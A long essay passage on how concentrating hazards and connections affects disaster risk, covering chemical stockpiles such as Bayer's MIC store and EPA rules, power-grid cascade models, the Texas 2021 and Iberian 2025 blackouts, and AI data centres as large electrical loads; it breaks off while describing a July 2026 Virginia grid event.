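In August 2008 a vessel in a pesticide unit at Institute exploded, killing two workers. A nearby tank holding about six tonnes of MIC survived, but a direct hit from the debris might have opened it. The following year Bayer announced a $25 million project to cut its MIC store by 80%. In early 2011 it decided to phase out the pesticides that required MIC, citing commercial reasons. It had planned to restart production in the meantime, but residents sued, and in March Bayer abandoned the restart.

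Safety only partly explains why the store shrank and then disappeared. The 80% cut came after an accident and under pressure from Congress, but the rest was eliminated when the products were no longer worth making.

Congress also paid for a study of the alternatives. In *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), the National Research Council found that the plant's owners had considered other processes over the years but had not systematically built the principles of inherently safer design into their analyses. It found no option that was better in every respect. Some routes to the same pesticides avoid MIC but still use phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War. Another option was to consume MIC as soon as it was made, so that very little existed at any moment.

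DuPont already worked that way at its plant in La Porte, Texas. In November 2014, about 24,000 pounds of a different chemical, methyl mercaptan, leaked in the same pesticide operation and killed four workers. The accident shows that a site that has removed one hazard may still have other serious ones. It doesn't count against DuPont's choice, because a large store of MIC would have made the plant even more dangerous.

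### What accident records show about size

Perrow also suspected that large plants were more dangerous, and the filings under EPA's programme allow a rough test because each facility must report its accidents over the previous five years. Kleindorfer, Belke and colleagues (2003), in *Accident Epidemiology and the U.S. Chemical Industry*, described the first round of filings, which covered more than 15,000 facilities. *The Role of Hazardousness and Regulatory Practice in the Accidental Release*, a related analysis of the same filings, looked for associations between facility characteristics and accidents from 1995 to 1999 involving 77 toxic and 63 flammable substances. Facilities with more employees reported more accidents, as did those with greater "hazardousness", which is essentially how far a facility's stocks exceeded the thresholds.

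This evidence is weaker support for small plants than it appears. A site with more employees has more people who can get hurt, and an injury can make an accident reportable. Large and small sites also do different work. A refinery runs hot, high-pressure processes all day, while a small waterworks may only draw gas from a cylinder. The filings also leave out every site below the thresholds, including those with the smallest stores.

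A larger plant can also have more accidents than a smaller one but fewer per ton stored. Suppose a plant holds ten times as much stock as its neighbour and has three accidents for every one at the neighbour. Replacing it with ten plants like the neighbour would raise the number of accidents from three to ten. Whether the total harm would still fall depends, as before, on how fast damage grows with size, and the published associations don't settle that.

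The later filings allow a test closer to an experiment because they follow the same sites over time. Among the 10,446 facilities that filed in both rounds, Kleindorfer and colleagues found that the accident rate fell significantly, mostly because fewer accidents injured workers. Accidents with consequences outside the fence did not become less common, and the facilities themselves became more hazardous. Thousands of sites left the programme, many of them with smaller stocks, but those that stayed held more on average. Better management seems to have made work inside these plants safer without reducing the stocks that make them targets.

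### What smaller plants cost

Engineers explain the growth of chemical plants with the "six-tenths rule", a rule of thumb that the cost of building a plant rises roughly with its capacity to the power 0.6, so larger plants cost less per unit of capacity. The main reason is that the cost of a tank or reactor depends largely on the metal in its walls, and when a vessel's volume doubles, its surface grows by only about 60%.

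Suppose a plant that makes 100,000 tonnes a year costs $100 million. One with twice the capacity costs about $152 million (100 × 2^0.6), while two of the original size cost $200 million, so the larger plant costs 24% less to build per tonne of capacity. The extra cost of dividing production grows with the number of plants. Ten plants, each with a tenth of the capacity of a single large one, cost about two and a half times as much to build.

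That is usually far more than the reduction in risk is worth. In the earlier example, dividing a hazard among ten sites with some shared failures saved $810,000 a year in expected losses. If the original plant cost $100 million, ten small ones would cost $151 million more, and at 5% interest the extra capital alone would cost $7.5 million a year. The hazard would have to be about nine times greater to justify the extra cost.

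Market growth, as well as economies of scale, affects how large a plant companies build. Marvin Lieberman examined both in his 1987 study of plant size in chemical processing, published in the Journal of Industrial Economics. In a fast-growing market a company can soon sell everything a large plant makes, but in a slow one the plant may stand half idle for years, which wipes out the saving from its size. Two smaller plants near their customers may also save on freight. The six-tenths rule therefore overstates the extra cost of building smaller, though probably not by enough to reverse the result of the example.

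The rule is compatible with Perrow's argument because it applies to a plant's capacity, and a large plant can have a small store. If Flixborough's reactors had converted more of the cyclohexane on each pass, the plant could have made the same product with smaller vessels, and might have cost less. A company that keeps less in stock mainly loses protection against late deliveries, plus any discount for buying in bulk.

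Replacing a hazardous chemical in an existing plant can cost much more than it did at Blue Plains, which needed new tanks and pumps but kept much the same treatment process. About 40 US refineries use hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic acid, to make a component of petrol. Alternatives include sulphuric acid and newer ionic liquids, but EPA cites estimates of $50 million to $900 million to modify or replace a single unit.

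### More deliveries

The main objection to smaller stores is that they move the danger to roads and railways. A store that holds 30 tons can't take the load of a 90-ton rail car. If the plant still needs 10 tons of chlorine a day, the supplier has to replace each rail car with four or five lorries carrying about 20 tons each. This means more journeys for the same amount of chlorine, on roads shared with other traffic, but a crash can release at most about 20 tons instead of 90. Whether the total risk rises depends on how often each kind of vehicle leaks and who lives along the route.

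An accident at Graniteville, South Carolina, gives some sense of the harm a chlorine release can do. In January 2005, a freight train ran onto a siding because a crew had left a switch in the wrong position, and hit a parked train. One 90-ton tank car split and released about 60 tons of chlorine. Nine people died, and about 5,400 had to leave their homes. Graniteville was a small mill town and the accident happened in the middle of the night, so a release in a city could be much worse, but nine deaths is still far fewer than the millions of people Perrow described as endangered.

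A plant can also shift risk by leaving the material in the rail car. A tank car waiting on a siding outside the fence generally counts as transport, so the plant can report a smaller store while the same quantity stands a few hundred yards away. EPA's programme covers fixed sites, not vehicles, so a leak from the car would not appear in its accident figures either. The regulator could then record an improvement even though the danger had only moved.

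The objection is much weaker when a plant switches to a safer chemical. Replacing one 90-ton rail car of chlorine takes about 750 tons of bleach with 12% available chlorine, or some 38 lorry loads of 20 tons each. The extra deliveries will lead to more crashes, but spilled bleach, though it burns skin and kills fish, does not by itself send a deadly cloud across a city. Refineries face a similar trade-off when they use sulphuric acid instead of hydrogen fluoride. They need far more of it and usually send it away for cleaning, but it doesn't readily form a toxic cloud when it spills.

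Substitution raises a different problem further up the supply chain, because factories make bleach from chlorine. When hundreds of waterworks switch to bleach, much of the chlorine they used goes to their bleach suppliers instead. Kuehne Chemical's bleach plant in South Kearny, New Jersey, a few miles from Manhattan, long reported a worst-case zone with about 12 million people in it. Many small targets had become safer partly by relying on this large one. A bleach factory next to the plant that makes its chlorine doesn't need chlorine delivered by rail. Some waterworks go further and make their own bleach on site from salt and electricity, so they need no chlorine deliveries and keep no large stock of it. This is about as close as the industry gets to shrinking one target without enlarging another.

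### The American rule in late 2026

Until recently, federal rules left these choices almost entirely to owners. In 2017 EPA required refineries, chemical makers and paper mills to analyse safer alternatives, but it withdrew the requirement in 2019. A new rule in 2024 restored it for refineries and chemical makers. Under that rule, 662 facilities would also have to assess whether inherently safer designs were practicable and then put at least one safeguard in place. These facilities are refineries that use hydrogen fluoride, plants within a mile of another refinery or chemical maker, and plants with a recent accident.

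Even this rule did not require smaller stores. An owner could comply by building a dike or a blast wall, or by using an equivalent combination of alarms and procedures.

In February 2026 EPA proposed to drop these duties for existing plants and to require only an initial analysis, and only for newly built processes. The proposal was still pending in late September, according to *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, a critique by the campaign group Earthjustice. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond had expected a final rule in late 2026 (*RMP Rulemaking Redux*). A court challenge to the 2024 rule is on hold, according to DLA Piper's *EPA proposes rollback of prescriptive risk management program* (2026). Unless EPA changes the 2024 rule first, facilities must comply with it by 10 May 2027.

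EPA defends the proposal mainly on cost. Accidents at the 662 facilities caused an average of $278 million in damage a year over ten years. Analysing alternatives and installing safeguards there would cost about $209 million a year. The rule would therefore have to prevent three-quarters of the damage to pay for itself, and EPA knows of no evidence that it would prevent even half.

That is a serious argument, but it relies on a ten-year record with no catastrophe. Suppose the 662 facilities together had a one-in-200 chance each year of a disaster costing $20 billion. That risk would add $100 million a year to the expected damage, and the rule would then have to prevent 55% of the total. There would still be a 95% chance of seeing no such disaster in ten years. Nobody knows the real probability. EPA acknowledges that its damage figures also omit some harms it could not price.

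EPA also argues that most accidents with effects beyond the fence, 73% of them, happened at other facilities. But there are about 11,500 facilities in the programme, and the 662 are only 6% of them. Their rate of such accidents was about six times that of the rest. (Some of that gap is built in, because a recent accident is one way to join the group. And they caused only 6.4% of the off-site property damage, roughly in line with their numbers.)

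New Jersey has had a similar requirement for years. In 2019 EPA concluded that accident rates there were no lower than elsewhere, but in 2022 it decided that the state's refineries and chemical plants had too few accidents, between none and two a year, to support any conclusion. The later view is the better one. Even with more data, a count of accidents would be the wrong test for smaller stores, because a plant that halves its stock may have just as many leaks, and the benefit would be that less escapes.

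EPA's concern that a new process can bring unfamiliar hazards is reasonable, and the National Research Council's study of MIC supports it. That concern is a good reason to let engineers choose the method for each site, but a weaker argument against requiring them to assess safer alternatives.

### AI in the control room

Better control could in principle let a plant store less in its tanks, since some of what it stores is there to absorb swings in the process. Better control could also make larger and more tightly connected plants easier to run. Documented deployments so far show neither effect.

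The best-known example of AI control in a chemical plant is in Japan. In early 2022 the control-system company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and error in simulation, run a distillation column for 35 days. It adjusted valves that operators had previously set by hand. The plant, by then part of ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system in 2023. Yokogawa reported that the system kept the product within specification and used 40% less steam than manual control. These savings of energy and labour were in an existing column, and Yokogawa did not report any reduction in the material on site or any plans for a bigger plant.

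If a company did use such a system to justify smaller tanks, it would be giving up slack because it trusted its software. That may be worthwhile when the tank holds something like MIC. But the plant would then need the controller to work well all the time, because operators would have less time to step in during an upset. In EPA's scheme, an AI controller is an active measure, like an alarm, and does not by itself make a process inherently safer. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint in *Unsafe at any AUC*, that AI development generally pays too little attention to designing hazards out.

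The 2008 explosion at Institute happened while the pesticide unit was starting up with a new computer control system. Operators had too little training on the system and bypassed safety interlocks to get the unit running. AI was not involved. A better controller might have made an accident less likely, but the six tonnes of MIC nearby would have been just as dangerous.

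## Power grids: how connections both prevent and spread blackouts

A chemical plant becomes a smaller target when it stores less, but a power grid already stores very little because power stations have to generate most electricity at the moment people use it. The choice for a grid is instead how much territory to connect. A larger grid lets each area draw on more power stations and share their reserves, but it also lets a failure spread further.

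### How a cascade spreads

Suppose three equal lines carry power from a group of power stations to a city. Each carries 300 MW and can safely carry 400 MW. If one line fails, its load shifts at once to the other two, which then carry 450 MW each. Overloaded lines heat up, so automatic equipment disconnects them to prevent damage. When the second line disconnects, the third has to carry all 900 MW and disconnects too. The city loses power although only one line was faulty.

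If each line had started at 250 MW, the same fault would have left 375 MW on each of the other two, and nothing more would have happened. Operators normally run a grid with enough margin that losing any single line or power station overloads nothing else. They call this the N-1 rule. A cascade therefore usually needs a second problem to occur before operators have adjusted to the first.

A broken wire put a 400 kV line in the Czech Republic out of service on 4 July 2025, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). (ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's transmission operators, the companies that run the high-voltage network.) Generation in one part of the network then fell unexpectedly, and within a couple of minutes the remaining lines were increasingly overloaded. A 220 kV line disconnected, followed by the area's last two connection points, which left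 the area an electrical island with much more demand than generation.

An island in that position has very little time. In Europe, alternating current runs at 50 cycles a second, a frequency set by the speed of the generators. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. Automatic equipment then cuts off some customers to restore the balance. In the Czech case this was not enough, and the island collapsed immediately. (Operators can also create islands on purpose to stop a cascade, but each island needs enough generation of its own.)

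### The best size for a grid

Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2014), in *Does size matter?*, tried to find the size at which the benefits and dangers of connection balance. They simulated grids of 100 to 1,600 nodes over long periods. A node is a point where lines meet and where power can enter or leave, and each had about three lines. Every simulated day follows the same rules:

1. Demand grows by 0.005%, or about 1.8% a year, with random variation from day to day.
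2. Each line has a 0.025% chance of failing by accident.
3. If a line fails, the program works out how to supply everyone with the lines and generators that are left, and cuts off customers only when it has to.
4. Any line that this solution overloads then fails with probability *p*. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until no more lines fail, and the demand it has cut off is the size of the blackout.
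5. Lines involved in a blackout gain about 7% in capacity. Generators expand whenever the spare generating capacity falls below a set margin of 20%.

In the simulation, growing demand keeps using up spare capacity, and lines get stronger only where a blackout has exposed a weakness. The grid therefore stays fairly close to its limits.

Carreras and colleagues compared one grid of 1,600 nodes with sixteen unconnected grids of 100 nodes each. The sixteen small grids had more blackouts in total, because a small grid has fewer alternative sources and routes for power when demand jumps. The average blackout cut off about the same share of total demand in both cases. But the small grids had many medium-sized blackouts and almost no very large ones. Blackout sizes in the large grid had a "power-law tail", which means that the probability of a blackout falls only slowly as its size increases.

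On those figures alone, the large grid is better, because it has fewer blackouts of the same average size and so loses less power in total. The result changes when Carreras and colleagues calculate the cost of a blackout, which they do by multiplying the power lost by the duration. They had no direct data on durations, so they assumed that duration is proportional to the power lost. The cost then grows with the square of the blackout's size, the case of *a* = 2 in the earlier calculation, so the rare giant blackouts can dominate the total.

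With squared costs and a *p* of 0.037, one connected grid does better than separate 100-node grids up to about 1,000 nodes, and worse beyond that. Its advantage is greatest at 332 nodes, which they call the optimal size. The optimum depends heavily on *p*:

| Chance that an overloaded line fails (*p*) | Best size, in nodes |
|---|---|
| 0.075 | 230 |
| 0.037 | 332 |
| 0.028 | 449 |
| 0.018 | 656 |
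| 0.009 | 1,895 |

Halving *p* roughly doubles the best size. The last figure is an extrapolation, because the largest simulated grid had 1,600 nodes. Present-day grids are probably not as reliable as that figure assumes.

Automated control that stops overloads from spreading makes larger grids worthwhile. A controller that moved power away from an overloaded line in time would lower *p*, and cutting *p* from 0.037 to 0.018 would roughly double the best size, from 332 nodes to 656. A controller that sometimes made overloads worse would raise *p*, and doubling it to 0.075 would reduce the best size to 230 nodes.

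The model has no controller, so Carreras and colleagues did not test this interpretation of one parameter. The model also leaves out common-cause failures. If one program ran all sixteen small grids and failed, none of them would have a link through which to get help. Dividing the wires while keeping one controller could therefore combine the drawbacks of connected and separate grids.

The optimal sizes can't be used as design figures. A node doesn't correspond to a fixed number of people, the simulated networks are much more uniform than real ones, and the index covers only blackouts, not the financial savings from running a large grid in ordinary times. Each blackout starts with random line failures, not with a storm that damages a whole region. The simulation also uses the "DC approximation", a standard simplification that models power flow but ignores changes in voltage.

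The assumption that cost grows with the square of the power lost matters most. If blackouts of every size lasted equally long, cost would be proportional to the power lost, and the large grid would have lower blackout costs.

In *The equal load-sharing model of cascade failures in power grids*, Scala and De Sanctis Lucentini (2015) give a similar warning that doesn't depend on costs. In their model, the load of each failed line spreads equally over all the surviving lines. As the number of lines grows, the range of loads at which the grid might hold or collapse narrows, so the breakdown is more abrupt. They raise this as a concern about plans to join national grids into "super-grids". Their model exaggerates the danger, though, because the simulated grid cannot break into islands, so every such collapse is total.

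### How many links to build

Two grids can be partly connected. Carreras and colleagues suggest that tightly connected regions with weak links between them might combine the benefits of connection and separation. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, studied that arrangement with a "sandpile" model. A computer program drops grains of sand, which stand for load, on random nodes. When a node holds as many grains as it has links, it topples and sends one grain along each link. The neighbours may then topple too. A small fraction of the grains disappears as they move, so the sand does not pile up for ever.

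One study set up two networks of 2,000 nodes, gave every node three links within its own network, and then linked some nodes to the other network. It counted a cascade as large if it toppled more than half the nodes in one network. As the share of nodes with an outside link rose from 0.1% to about 7.5%, the chance of a large cascade in a given network fell by 70%. Beyond that share, the chance rose again.

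The first few links between two power grids help because most cascades are small, so load that crosses to the neighbouring grid usually stops there. With many links, cascades from the neighbouring grid arrive more often, and load that has left can return. Each new link also adds capacity, so the system holds more load that can feed a cascade.

The largest cascades across the two networks grew as more links were added between them, mostly because of the extra load that came with the new links. When Brummitt and colleagues redirected existing links instead, the largest cascades hardly grew. Power companies usually connect grids by building new lines, often to move more power, so the case with added links is probably the realistic one. A company could reasonably build a link that protects its own customers and still make the worst regional blackout larger.

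The best number of links may also differ between neighbouring networks. When one network had more capacity than the other, the best share of nodes with outside links was about 5% for the weaker network and about 30% for the stronger one. Brummitt and colleagues also ran the model on maps of two real grids in the south-eastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and eight lines between them. Doubling the lines to sixteen reduced the largest cascades in one of the grids, which suggests that the two grids had fewer links than the model's optimum.

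Joining networks makes small cascades more common in the sandpile model but makes small blackouts rarer in the model by Carreras and colleagues. The second result is more believable for electricity. A connected grid can bring in power from elsewhere when a local generator falls short, and the sandpile model has no equivalent of a shortage. Sand also moves only to neighboring nodes, while the loss of a power line can overload another line far away. The share of 7.5% therefore shouldn't be used to plan construction. In both models, however, joining the parts makes the worst failure of the whole system larger.

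### Large cities and large blackouts

*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) traces very large blackouts to the sizes of cities. Carreras and others had attributed them to the way a grid grows until it runs close to its limits.

City populations follow a power law, with many small cities and a few very large ones. In the United States, the number of customers who lose power in a blackout follows a power law with almost the same exponent. With an exponent of α, the chance of a blackout affecting more than *x* customers is proportional to *x*^−α. Nesti and colleagues use α = 1.37 for cities in their simulations, and at that value doubling *x* reduces the chance to about 39% of what it was.

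The model has three stages. In the planning stage, every city generates an equal share of the total power, and the resulting flows determine how strong each line must be. In the second stage, operators choose the cheapest generation that keeps every line below a safety limit, a fraction λ of its full strength. In the emergency stage, one random line fails, the flows shift, and lines carrying more than their full strength fail one after another. If the network splits into islands, each island reduces its supply or demand until the two match.

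The largest blackouts occur when one city is much larger than the rest. Suppose a network has six nodes and only one is a city. Each of the other five supplies a fraction λ/6 of the city's demand. If λ is 0.9 and a cascade cuts off two of them, the city loses 2 × 0.9/6, or 30%, of its supply. If the city were ten times as large, the same break would cause a blackout ten times as large.

Grid design affects how often large blackouts happen, but in this model it doesn't affect the exponent. Lowering λ from 0.9 to 0.8, which leaves more spare capacity on every line, would make a blackout of any given large size only about 15% less likely if the lines still failed in the same order. Nesti and colleagues therefore doubt that stronger networks are the best protection, and suggest local generation and storage that would let customers get through a blackout of a certain length.

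The exponent also makes the expected cost of blackouts depend heavily on how cost grows with size. When α is 1.37, the average blackout size is finite, but the average of the squared size is infinite unless something limits the largest blackout. In a real grid, the limit is total demand. If cost grows with the square of size, the few largest blackouts account for most of the expected cost, and an estimate from an ordinary decade will be far too low. But Nesti and colleagues cite evidence that very long blackouts are much rarer, relative to ordinary ones, than very large blackouts are. That is hard to reconcile with the assumption by Carreras and colleagues that duration grows in proportion to size.

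The theory has only partial support from a real network. In simulations on a model of the German grid with fewer than 600 nodes, blackout sizes did not follow a power law. Nesti and colleagues had expected this because the theory assumes random city sizes, and with a fixed set of cities the pattern appears only in a network of around 10,000 nodes. The simulations did support the mechanism. Even with heavily loaded lines, 90% of the blackouts involved only a single split in the network, rather than a long series of small losses.

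If they are right, Perrow's concentrations of people matter for grids as well as flood plains. Cutting a national grid into regional ones would do less than Carreras and colleagues expect, because the region with the largest city would still have to supply it. Putting more of the supply inside the city would be a more useful way to reduce concentration.

### Texas, February 2021

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), with only a few links to the rest of the country. In February 2021 an Arctic front reached Texas and the states to its north and east, and power stations across the region failed. The federal inquiry's report, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), allows a comparison between ERCOT and two better-connected neighbours, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) to the north and the southern part of the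 Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) to the east. The durations below come from a presentation by the inquiry's staff, FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021).

| | Texas (ERCOT) | SPP | MISO South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average generation out of service | 34,000 MW for over two days | 20,000 MW for over four days | 14,500 MW for two days |
| Most demand cut off at once for lack of power | 20,000 MW | 2,700 MW | 700 MW |
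| Total time with customers cut off | Nearly three days | About five hours | Over two hours |

Texas cut off nearly 60 MW of demand for every 100 MW of missing generation, while SPP cut about 14 MW. The main difference was imports. Texas could import only slightly more than 1,000 MW. MISO drew nearly 13,000 MW from areas further east where the weather was milder, and passed some of it on to SPP. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died, mostly because of the outages.

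Imports explain much of this large gap, though the comparison is imperfect because the cold did less damage to power stations outside Texas. If Texas had been able to import as much as MISO did, the worst cut would have been about 8,000 MW instead of 20,000 MW.

It is less clear whether that much power could have reached Texas. It would have had to cross SPP or MISO South, where imports were already overloading lines. MISO cut off another 2,000 MW of customer demand in separate local emergencies to protect the network, and SPP's worst moment came after MISO reduced the power it was passing on. A link is most useful when it reaches beyond the area affected by the shared cause, and here that area was very large.

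Better preparation might have helped more than links between grids. Across the region, 81% of freezing failures happened at temperatures above the lowest that owners said their units could withstand. Many of these failures would have been prevented if the equipment had worked at the temperatures its owners stated.

The Texas grid also came close to total collapse. In the early hours of 15 February, its frequency fell so low that operators had nine minutes to stop about 17,000 MW of generation from disconnecting automatically, which they did by cutting off customers. Had the grid collapsed, its small number of links would have protected its neighbours. Those links also use direct current, which carries a set amount of power without forcing both grids to share one frequency.

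None of the three models describes this event well. In the models, a failed line or a dropped grain of sand starts a disturbance that spreads through the network. In Texas, the cold disabled hundreds of power stations separately, and operators then deliberately cut off customers to prevent a cascade. The Texas grid was separate from other electrical grids but still depended on the gas network. Many of its power stations burned gas, while gas wells and processing plants needed electricity. Some of the emergency cuts disconnected gas facilities that supplied the power stations.

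Even so, the event supports one result of Carreras and colleagues, that a small grid has fewer ways to cope with a local shortage. The figures in the table happen to fit their assumption about duration, since the Texas outage cut off about thirty times as much demand as the one in MISO South and lasted about thirty times as long. But the weather probably set those durations, and the blackout in Spain and Portugal was larger than the one in Texas and much shorter.

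### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reported that Spain lost 25,638 MW and took 16 hours to restore power, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours. Investigators published their final report in March 2026. According to the accompanying slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), this was the first blackout in Europe that began with voltage rising too high.

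Voltage tends to rise when lines carry little power. Operators can lower it by using generators or devices called shunt reactors to absorb "reactive power", which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. In Spain, several of these controls were weak at once. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage was. Some conventional power stations did not follow the levels the operator had set. Staff had to connect the shunt reactors by hand, and by 12:32 they had connected only 58% of the capacity. Spain also had little margin before generators began to disconnect, because it let its 400 kV network run at up to 435 kV, compared with Portugal's limit of 420 kV.

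Earlier that day, power and voltage had been swinging back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure that stopped the swings, but it also left lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. The cascade then took about half a minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
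| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have all disconnected |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. The automatic defence made no difference because it was designed for a shortage of power. It cut off customers, which does not lower the voltage and can raise it.

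The Iberian blackout was much closer to a normal accident than Fukushima was. A measure against one problem contributed to another, and devices that protected individual plants combined to bring down the grid. The operators' calculations that morning had shown that the grid was secure under the N-1 rule. But some of the causes were ordinary failures. Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the disconnections broke the rules on when a generator may disconnect. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that the Spanish operator had already identified the problem with renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules.

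Small generators contributed to the blackout, though nobody can measure well by how much. Rooftop solar panels connect to the grid through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current and switch off if the voltage is too high. Many switched off as the voltage rose, so the homes and businesses under the panels drew more power from the main network. This reduced the load on some lines and raised the voltage further.

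Local network companies had no actual output data for generators below 1 MW, pv magazine reports. Investigators of the Iberian blackout relied partly on totals that two inverter manufacturers supplied voluntarily. In the first 57 seconds after 12:32, demand on the local networks appeared to rise by about 317 MW. This could have been rooftop solar disconnecting, a real increase in demand, or both, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. In any case, the 317 MW was a modest share of the total, since the large plants lost over 2,000 MW in the next twenty seconds or so.

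Rooftop panels are about as deconcentrated as generation can be, with a great many sites and owners and no central controller. They still failed together because their inverters reacted similarly to the same high voltage. In the beta-factor model, *b* was high even though the equipment was small and widely spread. (Data centres can disconnect from a grid together for the same reason, which removes demand instead of supply.) The panels' separation also made the grid harder to run, because operators could not see what the panels were doing. Dividing control among thousands of owners had removed the single point of failure, but nobody had set up a way to coordinate the panels.

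Few links join Spain and Portugal to the rest of Europe, and this limited the spread of the April 2025 blackout. A small area of south-west France lost power briefly, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports no significant disturbance anywhere else. Within hours, links to other grids were helping to restore supply. *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*, published by ACER, the European energy regulators' agency, credits the connections with France and Morocco, along with power stations such as hydroelectric plants.

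Spain's investigation recommended more connections with other countries, according to PV Tech's *Investigation finds renewables not responsible for Spain's April blackout*. More links would help in a shortage like the one in Texas, but their value in this blackout is less obvious. Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so operators have to control voltage largely with equipment close to the problem. If Spain had been more tightly connected and its voltage control had still failed, the collapse might have spread further into France. This is speculation, and the three models can't test it because they don't include voltage.

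### Long-distance trade and deregulation

In *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems*, Titz, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) simulated how the risk of large blackouts from overloaded lines might change as Europe cuts its emissions. Their 600-node model covered a year in three-hour steps. At each step, the grid met the N-1 rule, meaning it could lose any single line without overloading the others. They then removed every possible pair of lines, disconnected any others that became overloaded, and continued until the cascade stopped or the grid split. This gave about 1.1 billion double failures for each level of emissions.

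After a split, the outcome for each part depends on how quickly its frequency changes. Heavy spinning generators resist the change because of the energy stored in their motion, which engineers call inertia. The rate of change, in cycles per second each second, is:

50 × power imbalance / (2 × stored energy)

If a split leaves one part of a grid 10 GW short of power and its generators store 500 gigawatt-seconds of energy, the frequency falls at 0.5 hertz per second. If they store only 200 gigawatt-seconds, it falls at 1.25 hertz per second. Titz and colleagues assume that any part blacks out completely when the rate exceeds 1 hertz per second, as it does in the second case.

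The reference case has emissions at 58% of the 1990 level, close to today's. A grid with zero emissions has fewer heavy generators, and its power travels further because wind and solar farms are often far from cities. Blackouts after a double failure become about ten times as common. Those that cut off more than 80% of demand become about a hundred times as common, but remain rare. The simulation assumes that nobody strengthens the grid in the meantime. It also treats all double failures as equally likely and leaves out voltage, so it is of little use for judging the risk of another blackout like Spain's.

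Reducing the risk looks fairly cheap. At 20% of 1990 emissions, twelve additional lines would bring the most severe blackouts back to the reference level for about €140 million a year. At zero emissions, either extra lines or extra inertia would do so for less than €2.5 billion a year. But the lines help only if companies leave the new capacity unused as a safety margin. If they use it to trade more power, transfers between regions grow, and the imbalances are larger if the grid splits. Any system that dispatches power at the lowest cost, including an AI system, would fill that capacity unless a rule reserved it. Titz and colleagues note that current regulation generally favours full use of the lines. They also mention the option of spreading wind and solar farms more evenly so that less power has to travel.

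Perrow made a related complaint about the United States in *The Next Catastrophe*, arguing that deregulation had led to wider blackouts. This is plausible because lines that utilities had built partly to help one another in emergencies began to carry routine trade over long distances, which left less spare capacity when something failed. Titz and colleagues likewise write that linking electricity markets increases transfers between regions and so raises the risk of cascades. However, they take this from earlier research and do not compare a deregulated market with a regulated one in their simulations.

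It is unclear from past blackouts whether deregulation made them larger. The largest in North America, in August 2003, came after deregulation and spread from Ohio to Michigan, Ontario and New York. But the north-eastern blackout of 1965 cut off about 30 million people decades before deregulation. Demand and the grid also grew between 1965 and 2003, and either could have made blackouts larger.

Texas and Spain offer some evidence about whether deregulation makes companies careless, which is a separate question from how far blackouts spread. Texas has one of the most deregulated electricity markets in the United States, while traditional regulated utilities serve most of SPP's territory. Yet FERC and NERC found that 15% of generating units in SPP had no winter weather plan, compared with 7% in Texas, so deregulation alone evidently doesn't explain that kind of neglect. Spain fits Perrow's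 view better. Many companies own its power stations, so the grid operator depended on rules to make them control the voltage, but conventional plants faced no financial penalty for failing to follow the operator's instructions.

Perrow's claim is therefore a reasonable but unproven hypothesis. Testing it properly would require comparing blackout sizes before and after deregulation while accounting for growth in demand and in the network.

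## AI data centres as concentrated electrical loads

AI also concentrates risk through the electricity it uses, even on power grids where it controls nothing. PJM (2026), which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, reports that its region already has about 10 GW of large computing sites and could add up to 30 GW more by 2030. (One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Much of this demand is close together. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives a maximum of 4,248 MW for the data centres in one part of Loudoun County, Virginia, and 2,186 MW for those in neighbouring Prince William County. In Texas, an ERCOT (2025) study of conditions in 2030–31 placed about 11.3 of 15.2 GW of large electronic loads in the west of the state and the Panhandle.

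### Why computing gathers in a few places

Developers train a large model by splitting the work among thousands of chips, some of which have to swap partial results many times within each step. A chip can typically exchange data with others in its own rack at least ten times as fast as with chips elsewhere in the building, so developers pack the chips tightly.

Ordinary cloud data centres cluster for a different reason. A bank that keeps live copies of its accounts in three buildings has to wait for all three to confirm each change, so the buildings can't be too far apart. Northern Virginia had a major internet exchange in the early 1990s, which attracted fibre and customers, and each new data centre then had a reason to locate near the others.

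Land and power matter more for the newest sites, which can be far from any city. Meta announced in 2025 that its Hyperion site in rural Louisiana would reach 2 GW and might eventually grow to 5 GW. Hyperion is an extreme case, but ordinary projects are large too. Cheng (2026), in *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*, lists eight sites that planned to connect to the Texas grid before July 2026. They totalled about 3.9 GW, an average of nearly 500 MW per site.

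### Northern Virginia, 22 July 2026

At 07:56 that morning, a wire pulled out of its metal sleeve on a 230 kV line in Ashburn, Virginia, and caused a short circuit. Dominion, the local utility, thinks badly tightened bolts let the sleeve overheat. Circuit breakers isolated the line within about a twentieth of a second (two or three cycles of the current), as they should.

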